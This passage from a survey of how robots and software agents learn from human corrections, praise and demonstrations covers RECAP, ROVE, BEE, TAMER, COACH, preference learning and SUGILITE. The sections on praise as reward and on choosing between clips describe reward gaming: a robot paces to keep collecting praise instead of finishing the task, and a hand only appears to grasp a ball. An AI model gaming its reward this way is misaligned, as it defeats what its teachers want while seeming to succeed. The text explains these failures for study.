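Compared with the same VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task, the final RECAP model more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, the hardest tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, although the paper does not include the number of drinks made or spoiled in that time.

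Two other reinforcement learning methods trained on the same T-shirt data performed much worse than RECAP, so more data alone does not explain RECAP's lead. However, none of the comparisons trained a model on an equal amount of extra demonstrations.

It is also unclear how much the corrections contributed. Without any, the robot completed 50% more T-shirt and shorts folds per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts. By then it was nearly as fast as the person who had demonstrated the task, which made it hard to correct. For espresso, the single round included 414 attempts without corrections and 429 with them, and the researchers did not test training without the corrected attempts. Box assembly used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them in each round. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

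In one experiment, researchers tried to eliminate a single error, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to practice alone, but its appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

### When the correction itself is clumsy

RECAP assumes that corrections are good, which is easier to defend for a robot with two arms and simple grippers than for a humanoid. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities corrected a humanoid robot with many-jointed hands. To take over, the teacher put on a virtual-reality headset and a motion-capture system and tried to match the robot's pose. Even skilled teachers then hesitated, pulled a hand back or needed time to adjust to the robot's position.

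The researchers therefore treat a correction as experience of mixed quality, from which the learner has to pick out the good parts. They divide each corrected attempt into three stages: the robot acts alone, the teacher adapts to the robot's position, and the teacher recovers and finishes the task. They apply a penalty worth 500 steps at the end of the adaptation stage. This trains the value function to score the robot's mistake and the teacher's fumbling as parts of a failure, and the recovery as part of a success.

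The value function also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. The squared error has a weight of 0.7 if an outcome is better than predicted and 0.3 if it is worse. Suppose that half of the recordings from one situation took another 100 steps to finish and half took 300. An ordinary average predicts 200 steps, but this weighting predicts 160, so a hesitant recovery that needs 190 steps is better than the average but worse than the weighted prediction. Only the 30% of actions with the highest advantage get a positive label, and the same rule applies to the teacher's actions.

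The researchers also trained the value function on 180 videos per task of people doing the job with their own hands, to cover more kinds of failure and recovery. Half of the videos show failed attempts. The VLA did not train on these videos because they contain no robot actions.

Over three rounds, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard, and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied all the corrections, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated. ROVE also had a higher average than the researchers' own version of RECAP, but the two differed both in how they trained the value function and in whether they treated the teacher's recovery as reliable, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The exact percentages are uncertain because each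 policy had only 20 trials on the whiteboard and 30 on the toaster.

### Trusting a correction in some directions only

A teacher may be precise about one aspect of a movement and careless about another. Someone guiding a charger into a socket might set one joint of the robot's arm to almost the same angle every time but vary another, because its angle hardly matters. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to decide how closely the robot should follow the teacher.

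BEE leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small policy that adjusts the VLA's proposed actions. A separate *correction model* learns from the teacher's interventions. Given the situation and the VLA's proposal, it predicts how the teacher would change each dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint, and how much that change would vary. BEE then measures how far the small policy departs from the predicted correction:

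ρ = (1/*D*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *â*ᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here *a*ᵢ is the policy's action in dimension *i*, *â*ᵢ is the VLA's proposed action plus the average correction, σᵢ is the predicted spread of the corrections, and *D* is the number of dimensions. Training aims to increase reward while keeping ρ below a fixed limit. In the charging task, the teacher's corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. Because the formula squares the spread, the same departure from *â*ᵢ counts about nine times as much in the most consistent joint. The robot has to follow the teacher closely in that joint but has more freedom to look for better actions in the others.

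Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other methods that improve a VLA's performance without changing the VLA itself. Like BEE, RLT trains a small policy with human corrections, but it does not distinguish between dimensions. DSRL adjusts the random noise from which the VLA generates its actions and uses no corrections. Each method got 90 attempts per task on a real two-armed robot, or 45 in simulation.

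| Task | VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Time under human control in training: RLT | Time under human control in training: BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
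| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% | 49.0% | 30.5% |

The results for the charger and the cloth cover only the final, precise part of each task. RLT had no public code, so Zhao and colleagues wrote their own version. With about three times as much data, it reached 96.7% on the charger. When they replaced BEE's separate limits with a single limit for the whole action, BEE did just as well with the charger but far worse with the snack packet. They expect the predicted spread to be less reliable where there are few corrections. They have not yet extended the method to several teachers, who might vary for different reasons.

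Zhao and colleagues also tried DAgger on the charger, and it reduced the VLA's success rate from 90% to 63.3%. Together with the HG-DAgger result in *ROVE*, this suggests that copying corrections alone can make a VLA worse. But both results come from papers that proposed a replacement for the older method they tested. The results also don't refute RECAP, which learns from the value of the robot's own actions as well as from corrections. Nobody has yet compared RECAP, ROVE and BEE on the same robot with the same corrections. Until then, it seems reasonable to trust corrections less the harder it is for a person to take over the robot.

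### Learning from failures that nobody corrected

A failed attempt requires much less work from the teacher than a correction, but it shows only that something went wrong, not what to do instead. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines failures with ordinary demonstrations, which contain good actions.

For each task, they recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts by a VLA, and had GPT-5.5 identify when each failed attempt started to go wrong. In simulation, its answer was within two action chunks of a person's in 95% of cases. They then added eight small networks to the VLA, each of which can adjust the internal signals that produce the next movement. These networks learn adjustments that lead to sensible actions by training on the demonstrations. The system learns when to use them from the recorded attempts: it should make no adjustments while the task is going well, and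 otherwise move the VLA's internal signals towards those from similar moments in successful attempts.

FailPatch raised the average success rate from 49.5% to 60.5% on four simulated tasks, and from 41.1% to 57.8% on three real ones. A standard reinforcement learning method reached 55.75% in simulation, although it used 128 new attempts for each of its 100 updates.

Yu and colleagues also tried adding "success: True" or "success: False" to the command, a cruder form of RECAP's labels. When they gave every action in an attempt the same label, success in simulation fell to 40.75%, probably because most failed attempts contain many good actions. Labelling only the part after the mistake as a failure raised the rate to 46%, still below the original VLA. Labels therefore need to contain more information about an action than whether the attempt failed, and RECAP's value function is one way to provide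 it.

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on practice. According to Infobae, the system first imitates demonstrations that people gave by remote control, then learns from stored successes and failures, with a check that prevents updates from making it worse. Finally, it practices briefly on the real robot to remove rare failures, which raised the success rate from about 90% to nearly 100%.

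The final system succeeded in all 1,000 test trials across eight tasks, including folding towels and opening jars, and it matched or beat expert human operators for speed. It also served fresh juice in a shopping centre for seven hours without a failure. Zhao and colleagues point out that RL-100 trains a network for a specific task instead of building on a VLA. Its results show that practice can make a robot highly reliable at a task it already knows, but they don't measure how quickly a person could teach it a new one.

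### What one sentence can fix

All these methods require a training run, or at least dozens of attempts, but the one-sentence corrections that Kwon and colleagues tested require neither. One of the researchers sorted the failures of two VLAs on 90 simulated household tasks into four types to find out which failures such a correction could fix.

| What went wrong | Example | Share of failing instructions, OpenVLA-OFT | Share of failing instructions, π0.5 |
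|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the instruction | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Moved too far, too little or too weakly | Closes the gripper a few centimetres too high | 23% | 22% |
| Gave up on the plan | Completes the first step but not the second | 5% | 7% |

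The researchers wrote corrections only for errors in the size of a movement, the only type such a sentence can fix. On tasks from the VLA's training, the corrections turned 65 of 139 failed attempts into successes. On unfamiliar tasks they did so for 33 of 328, but the researchers had written corrections for only four of the instructions for those tasks. On the real robot with the moved base, success with a familiar object rose from 10 of 30 attempts to all 30 in each of two tests. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed all 30 times with or without a correction, because the robot never got past the first step.

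The researchers wrote the sentences themselves, so the study does not show how well other people would do. When given the same videos and asked for the same kind of correction, GPT-5 mini fixed none of the simulated failures in up to ten tries each. Kwon and colleagues think people are better at judging how large an error was and when it happened, but they tried only one small model with a simple prompt.

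### Would the robot have succeeded anyway?

In most of their simulations, Kwon and colleagues applied their corrections only to attempts that had failed, and they did not check how many would have succeeded on a second try without correction. A VLA chooses its movements partly at random, so a failed attempt might succeed when simply repeated. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes.

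Researchers built a typical automatic corrector for an unchanged VLA. When the simulated arm stalls, a small network takes over for 40 steps, then hands control back. The network learned from rescues by a planning program, not by a human teacher. The researchers ran the VLA from each starting situation with and without the corrector, and also repeated the run without it.

In a task that involved hitting a block with a hammer, the VLA failed 46% of the time. The corrector rescued 63.5% of these failures, but 43.2% also succeeded when the VLA simply tried again. Some attempts that had succeeded without the corrector failed with it. The net effects were

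corrector: 46% × 63.5% − 54% × 29.1% ≈ 13.5 points

second try: 46% × 43.2% − 54% × 36.8% ≈ 0 points

The corrector therefore helped, but much less than the 63.5% suggests. On the other three tasks it made no detectable difference.

The researchers then replaced the learned corrector with a script that involved no learning. At a fixed time, the script moved the arm back to where it had been 120 steps earlier and let the VLA continue. This raised success on the hammer task by 15.3 points. The researchers detected no difference between the script and the learned corrector, but the results were too imprecise to establish that they work equally well. Pausing the arm did not help, so the improvement seems to have come from moving it back. On one of the other tasks, moving the arm back may have spoiled attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

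The corrector in this study could sense only the robot's joint angles. An object-tracking system such as OopsieRecover might do better than a retreat, and so might a VLA retrained with RECAP. The RECAP, ROVE and BEE experiments measured success over fresh trials, so lucky second tries did not inflate their results. But none of them included a scripted retreat, which would be an easy way to find out how much of the improvement requires a teacher.

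### From laboratories to fleets and workplaces

Several robots can share what they learn. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trains a single VLA for eight tasks, including restocking groceries, using practice and human interventions from 16 two-armed robots. The VLA's average success rate reached 95%, with the largest gains on long tasks, some of which took three to five minutes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) concerns a fleet of 96 robots. In its experiments, the human operators only mark the outcomes and reset the scene. This takes less skill than intervening, but the robots have to find every improvement themselves.

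Reimagine Robotics, whose founders used to lead Google DeepMind's Applied Robotics team, offers robots that it says workers can teach by showing them a task, watching them try it and correcting them on the spot. According to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’*, which relies on a company media release, the robots look after 3D printers overnight at a plastics business, where the customer's own staff have since automated the washing, curing and drying. Three more robots take apart old hard drives alongside people. The company gave no success rates and did not say how many corrections a new task takes.

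Teaching by remote control is still slow. Mint's *Workers in China are teaching robots everyday chores* cites a Reuters report on people who use headsets and controllers to train robots for jobs such as sorting crates and making coffee. Beginners sometimes needed 300 attempts to record one usable movement, and experienced trainers might need 50. Reuters also found that investment in these robots was growing faster than their ability to work outside planned demonstrations.

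## Teaching by approval, disapproval and comparison

A beginner can need hundreds of attempts to record one usable movement by remote control, but anyone who can see whether a robot did well can say "good" or "bad", even about a task they could not perform themselves. These judgements are hard to interpret, and each interpretation leads to a different learning algorithm. When an owner says "good" as a robot carries milk towards the refrigerator, the word could be a reward to collect, a statement that this was the right action, or a remark that the robot did better than usual.

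### Praise as a reward to collect

The simplest approach is to pass the teacher's judgements to an ordinary reinforcement learning program as rewards. The program then looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward over time, which may not be what the teacher wanted.

Suppose the robot is three steps from the refrigerator. The owner says "good" after each step towards it, which earns the robot 1 point, and grumbles after each step away, which loses it 0.5 points. The lesson ends when the robot arrives. If the robot stops one step short, steps back and then steps forward again, it gains a net 0.5 points and can repeat these two steps for more.

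| What the robot does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Walks straight to the refrigerator | 3 |
| Steps back and forward 10 times, then arrives | 8 |
| Steps back and forward 100 times, then arrives | 53 |
| Never arrives | Grows without limit |

Learning programs usually give later rewards less weight, but that does not solve this problem. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, a robot one step from the refrigerator gets 1 point for arriving and a total of about 2.1 for pacing forever. It therefore keeps pacing and never puts the milk away, even though each of the owner's judgements was reasonable.

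*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) calls such loops positive reward cycles and says that earlier research often ran into them. The owner could prevent this one by scolding the robot for a step back more strongly than they praise it for a step forward, but people tend to praise more strongly than they scold.

### How people use a reward button

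In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They used a mouse to send Sophie rewards between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The researchers told them that they could give Sophie feedback but could not tell it what to do. Sophie learned with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which used the reward but ignored the object.

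All but one participant taught the task successfully. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most participants gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of the lesson, when Sophie was still doing badly, so Sophie's progress does not explain the high share of praise. Participants may have wanted to encourage Sophie, or may have stopped criticising because Sophie did not visibly react.

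Many participants also tried to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Eight people directed fewer than half of their messages about objects at the last object Sophie had used. The algorithm treated each hint as a reward for whatever Sophie had just done. Many participants stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference.

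In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) found a similar bias in people teaching a simulated car to climb a hill by rocking back and forth. Ten people judged the car's actions, and 66.22% of their judgements were positive. Another ten suggested the next action instead, and their advice was almost twice as accurate. The researchers suspect that delay was the main reason. Advice such as "go left" is usually still right a moment later, but an untrained car may already be doing something else when the judgement "bad" arrives.

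### TAMER: predicting the teacher's judgement

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that a learner should not add up praise over time, because the teacher has already considered an action's consequences when judging it. In their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the learner predicts how the teacher would judge each action:

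1. The learner observes the situation *s* and takes the action *a* with the highest predicted judgement, *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*).
2. If the teacher presses the "good" or "bad" key, the learner compares this judgement with its prediction and adjusts the prediction.
3. If the teacher does nothing, the prediction stays the same, because the teacher may not have been paying attention.

With the owner's judgements from the refrigerator example, TAMER predicts 1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. It therefore steps forward every time, including the last. It also needs no special method for exploring, since the teacher can keep criticising a bad action until TAMER predicts a higher value for another one.

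When actions follow each other quickly, it is unclear which one the teacher is judging, so TAMER divides each judgement among recent actions according to how likely each is to have prompted it. For the hill-climbing car, which acted about every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed a delay of between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The action under way when the teacher pressed the key therefore gets no credit. The action just before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

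Nine people trained TAMER to play *Tetris* by giving it their judgements of its play. By the third game, it cleared an average of about 66 lines. A standard reinforcement learning program reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. The best programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

The original TAMER used a simple linear model, which could not learn from raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network. Before the lesson, they trained the first part of the network to compress two screen images from 51,200 numbers to 100, which left much less to learn from the teacher. The system also stored every judgement and trained on it repeatedly.

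Nine people each spent 15 minutes teaching Deep TAMER to play the Atari game *Bowling*, giving about 1,000 judgements each. Each trained copy played at least as well as its teacher, and six played better. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. The teachers tended to wait for the pins to fall, two to four seconds after the throw, before judging it, so Deep TAMER worked better when it allowed for delays of up to four seconds than when it allowed only for quick reactions. The researchers tried only this game, in which a teacher can easily see whether a throw was good.

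### Policy shaping: evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. If the teacher's judgements are correct with probability *C*, the probability that an action is right is

P(right) = *C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ)

where Δ is the number of times the teacher has called the action right in that situation, minus the number of times the teacher has called it wrong. If *C* is 0.7, one "right" gives a probability of 70%, two give 84% and three give 93%. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out and leave it at 50%. If *C* is 0.5, the teacher is guessing and the judgements change nothing.

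Further praise makes the learner more certain but does not add to its reward. The learner also gets rewards from the task, such as points in a game, and combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose that from its own experience it gives left a 60% probability and right 40%, and the teacher has praised left once. If it treats each action separately, left gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and right gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so it goes left 68% of the time.

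Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher in small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. They measured improvement on a scale where 0 meant no better than learning without a teacher and 1 was the maximum possible. When the teacher judged every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in *Pac-Man* and 0.45 in *Frogger*, while converting the judgements into rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher judged only half the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still scored higher in *Frogger* (0.22 compared with 0.05) but lower in *Pac-Man* (0.13 compared with 0.17).

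In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) repeated the *Pac-Man* test with 26 people, who judged recorded games. The learner then used their judgements while practising for 1,000 games.

| Source of judgements | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

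The simulated teacher did worse than the researchers had expected. It had only one strategy for winning, so it marked other good moves as wrong, whereas people may have approved of several strategies.

The participants stayed silent about 30% of the time, and what they thought silence meant affected how useful their other judgements were. When the researchers told 13 of them that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval, the average scores fell to 447 and 371. Telling the other 13 that it would treat silence as criticism made little difference.

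A learner can also treat silence as evidence. In BAM, Loftin and colleagues set in advance how likely a teacher is to stay silent after good and bad actions. Suppose a teacher says nothing after 30% of the actions they consider good and 10% of those they consider bad. If both kinds of action are equally common, there is a 75% chance that the teacher considers an action good when they say nothing after it.

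### COACH: better or worse than usual

TAMER and policy shaping both work best if a teacher always judges the same action in the same way. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people do this by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on green squares. After each move, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats.

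The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two attempts, the dog walked through the green squares, took a detour round them or took the best path, depending on the participant's group. In the third attempt, the dog took the detour in every group. The researchers then compared how the participants judged its first step.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two attempts | Mean judgement | Median judgement |
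|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best path | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse tended to praise the same step the others criticised. For a policy-shaping learner, early praise and later criticism would cancel out, leaving it unsure about a step the teacher now clearly dislikes.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats each judgement as an estimate of the advantage:

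*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

The advantage of an action is *Q* − *V*, where *Q* is the value of taking the action and then behaving as usual, and *V* is the value of the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose throwing a box of eggs into a corner is worth 0, leaving it on the counter is worth 5 and putting it in the refrigerator is worth 10. If the robot usually throws the eggs, leaving them on the counter has an advantage of 5 and deserves praise. Once the robot usually puts them in the refrigerator, leaving them on the counter has an advantage of −5. Putting them in the refrigerator then has an advantage of 0, so the teacher no longer needs to praise that action.

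COACH uses the teacher's judgement *f* to change the policy's settings θ directly:

θ_new = θ + α · *f* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

The dog study supports the general idea but not the exact formula. Under the formula, participants who had already seen the detour twice should have rated it close to 0, since the dog was behaving as usual. Instead they gave it the lowest average rating of any group, though not significantly lower than that of the group that had seen the best path. They may have expected the dog to improve.

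One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons, partly because it forgot what it had learned. In one test, the teacher used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and later rewarded it only once for staying. This was less than TAMER had predicted, so it lowered its prediction and the robot drove off. With COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. However, the teacher knew how COACH worked, and the comparison was informal.

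MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage. On the robot, they used a version that also applies each judgement to earlier actions. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can perform poorly when teachers judge actions by their immediate reward, by whether they are correct or even by their advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three kinds of feedback.

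COACH also needs a suitable setting for the teacher's reaction time. The setting was 0.2 seconds for the wheeled robot and just over a second in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks.

### Choosing between two clips

A teacher whose standards rise during a lesson can still say which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues built a method on such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017):

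1. The learner acts in a simulator, and the system cuts the recordings into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and chooses the better one.
3. A neural network called a reward model assigns a number to each step. Training adjusts these numbers so that the clips people prefer have higher totals.
4. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the learner to maximise the predicted reward, while the person compares newer clips.

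If the model gives the clips totals of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

This is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%.

With about 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as with hand-written rewards. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons, and the results varied more from game to game. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. But the learner also needed a lot of practice. Warnell and colleagues point out that the method ran about 10 million steps in a simulator while people compared clips, whereas Deep TAMER learned *Bowling* in a few thousand steps without a simulator.

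Comparisons do not fully prevent the circling problem. Adding 1 to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between clips of the same length unchanged, because both totals rise equally. But it makes a long attempt worth more than a short one, so a robot could again gain by delaying its arrival. One solution is to make every attempt the same length. The person must also be able to judge the clips correctly, and people misjudged clips in which a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp a ball.

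Researchers later applied the same method to LLMs. They had people compare pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those choices, and used reinforcement learning to train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard part of training chatbots.

### Marking whole attempts

In several robot systems from 2025 and 2026, including RECAP, people mark whole attempts as successes or failures instead of reacting to each movement. They can do this after the robot has finished, so they don't have to react quickly. But one mark covers thousands of movements, and TAMER's method of assigning credit by reaction time no longer works. RECAP instead uses its value function to estimate each action's advantage, which COACH takes directly from the teacher.

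Teachers can also replace scores with explanations. *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that 20 non-programmers taught football tactics in mixed reality, which adds virtual players to a real space. They acted out each tactic while explaining it, and a vision-language model turned this into a program. The system then acted out and explained what it had learned, and the participants corrected it with more words and movements. They could explain conditions that "good" or "bad" could not convey, for example that a player should pass if the defender follows but shoot if the defender stays back.

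## Teaching software agents: recorded actions, spoken rules and corrections in conversation

A silent recording leaves out conditions such as "shoot if the defender stays back", but a teacher who talks while demonstrating can supply them. Software agents were learning from narrated demonstrations in web browsers by 2007, and later in phone apps.

Software agents are in some ways easier to teach than robots. An agent can read the name and price of every item on a screen as text, while a robot has to recognise objects in camera images. The agent can also press exactly the button the teacher pressed, which avoids the small mismatches that push a robot arm off course. Many mistakes, such as ticking the wrong box, are easy to undo. Li, Mitchell and Myers (2021), in *Demonstration + Natural Language*, chose phone apps for teaching partly because app screens already present a task's objects and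 their relations in a form a program can extract.

Software is harder in other ways. A company can redesign its app overnight, and the button used in the lesson may move or disappear. The screen also shows only part of the app's state. Li and colleagues' agent could not learn to order one of everything on a menu, because it could not tell whether adding the first item had changed what else was available. Some actions also can't be undone. An agent can email the wrong person before anyone reacts, while an owner may have a second or two to stop a robot arm above the eggs.

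### PLOW: one narrated demonstration

*PLOW* (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007) describes an agent that learns web tasks from a single demonstration. The teacher does the task in a browser while giving a running commentary. Without the commentary, a rule such as "if A, do B, otherwise do C" would be very hard to learn, because the recording would show either B or C but not the condition A.

PLOW also uses the teacher's grammar to work out what will change the next time. One lesson, on finding hotels, included these phrases:

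| Teacher's words | What PLOW concludes | Main clue |
|---|---|---|
| "find hotels" | The task should produce a list of hotels | A plural with no article, after a verb of finding |
| "near an address" | The address will be different each time | "An" |
| "Put hotels here" | Always type the word "hotels" in this box | The word matches what the teacher typed |
| "Put the zip code here" | Use the zip code of the address already mentioned | "The", and the knowledge that addresses have zip codes |

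To find the right box again, PLOW searches the structure of the web page for a nearby label related to the teacher's words. If the teacher says "Put the name here" while filling in an author's name, PLOW finds the label "Author's name" and learns a rule that can also find the box for the title. After one lesson on finding the "books" tab, it found other tabs 95% of the time on Barnes & Noble's website and 98% on Amazon's.

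Demonstrating every repetition of a step would be tedious, so PLOW generalizes from an example. The teacher highlights some search results and says "here is a list of results", then highlights one title and says "This is the hotel name." PLOW extracts the other names and displays them in a column, where the teacher can spot an error and give a second example. It also prompts the teacher for how many results to collect, and can interpret answers such as "until the distance is greater than 2 miles".

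Independent evaluators gave 16 people a working day to teach any of ten new tasks, using any of four systems, including PLOW. One of the others learned by silent observation, another relied on a graphical editor, and the third required detailed knowledge of web code. Thirteen people used PLOW, and it accounted for 30 of the 55 tasks taught. Its average score was also the highest, but only 2.2 out of 4. Participants taught little more than three tasks each on average, partly because the software was unreliable and they could not easily check what it had learned.

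### LIA: step-by-step commands

*Conversational Learning*, by Arabshahi, Mazaitis and colleagues, uses as a case study LIA (Learning from Instruction Agent), a phone assistant that learns from verbal instructions. LIA starts with simple commands for email, timers and other phone functions. In the paper's example, a teacher asks it to notify their spouse whenever someone adds a Saturday meeting to the calendar. LIA cannot yet do this, so the teacher breaks the task into steps: check that the day is Saturday, create a text message, enter the spouse's number, write the message and send it.

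LIA then tries to apply the lesson to similar commands. After learning "tell my project team we will meet at 4pm", it could carry out "tell my assistant I will be busy at 4" without help. In a study of an early version, people who taught it email tasks reduced their effort by 39% when they reused what they had taught, but only half finished all the tasks.

A teacher could break a job down only into commands that LIA's designers had built in, so nobody could teach it to register for a university course, however clearly they explained the steps. Teachers also leave out conditions that another person would take for granted. Someone who says "whenever it snows at night, wake me up 30 minutes earlier" probably means only on workdays and only if it snows enough to slow the traffic. Arabshahi and colleagues suggest that adding the reason, "because I want to get to work on time", would help an agent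 work out these conditions.

### From "tap this item" to "tap the cheapest item"

*SUGILITE*, by Li, Azaria and Myers, removed the restriction to built-in commands by letting the teacher demonstrate unknown steps in any Android app, but a recorded tap does not include the reason for it.

Suppose a teacher is buying milk in a grocery app. The screen lists Farm milk at £1.20 with 900 reviews, Valley milk at £1.45 with 640 and Hill milk at £1.60 with 310. The teacher taps Farm milk. Next week Valley is at the top of the list, Farm costs £1.50 and Hill is on offer at £1.05. Several rules fit the original tap, but they would not all buy the same milk:

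| Possible rule | This week | Next week |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the item at the top | Farm | Valley |
| Tap the item called "Farm" | Farm | Farm |
| Tap the item with the most reviews | Farm | Farm |
| Tap the cheapest item | Farm | Hill |

A later version of SUGILITE settles the question by asking the teacher to explain the tap:

1. It reads the app's screen and turns it into a network of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, it might record that item 1 contains the price 1.20 and that item 1 is above item 2. It converts prices, distances and times to common units so that it can compare them.
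2. The teacher says "the cheapest milk". A parser translates this into a query, which in simplified form is

   (ARG_MIN containsPrice (join hasLabel "milk"))

The inner part collects every item labeled "milk", and ARG_MIN selects the one with the lowest price.
3. SUGILITE runs the query on the current screen. If the query returns only the item the teacher tapped, SUGILITE can save the query as the rule.
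4. If the query also returns other items, SUGILITE highlights the tapped item in red and the others in yellow. "The milk" would match all three cartons, so the teacher has to explain what distinguishes the tapped one.

The tap helps SUGILITE interpret the words, which explain why the user chose that item. But the check cannot catch a misleading explanation that happens to match the tapped item. "The one at the top" also selects only Farm milk this week, so SUGILITE would accept it and buy Valley milk next week. In a study with 45 participants, Li and colleagues found that people could give useful explanations that also applied to new situations.

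SUGILITE generalises commands in a similar way. If the teacher says "order a cup of iced cappuccino" and then taps "Iced Cappuccino" on a menu, it infers that the drink can vary. It then reads the other drinks from the same menu, so one demonstration covers all of them.

In lab studies, teaching a task took three to six times as long as doing it by hand, so teaching saves time only if the task comes up often. SUGILITE also operates apps on the visible screen, which interrupts anyone using the phone. A rule that selects the item with the lowest price can keep working when the items are reordered, but a major redesign of the app can break it.

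### Teaching what "hot" means

Even a clear command can contain a word that the agent cannot interpret. *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (2019) found that people often used vague concepts, especially in conditions. The paper introduced PUMICE, an extension of SUGILITE that therefore starts with the whole command and asks about each unknown part.

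If the teacher says "If it is hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino", PUMICE asks how to tell whether it is hot. The teacher can say that it is hot when the temperature is above 85°F, then show where a weather app displays the temperature. If the teacher later says "if the oven is hot, start the cook timer", PUMICE asks whether "hot" means the same thing here. The teacher says no, sets a threshold of 400 degrees and shows where the oven's app displays its temperature. PUMICE still treats "hot" as a temperature above a threshold, but uses the new threshold and gets the temperature from the oven's app.

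Referring to apps also helps people choose words that a phone can act on. Arabshahi and colleagues mention someone explaining "hot" as "when I'm sweating", which a phone cannot check. Li and colleagues report that people who saw screenshots of relevant apps used fewer vague or ambiguous concepts in their commands than people who saw none.

The same approach works for teaching new commands to a program that draws charts. With *ONYX* (2022), users can show the program what a new command means by changing the chart directly, using commands it already knows, or combining the two. *ONYX* (2023) found that people teaching such commands needed help with ambiguities and wanted to see which parts of their sentence the program had understood.

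### Written procedures and recorded workflows for LLM agents

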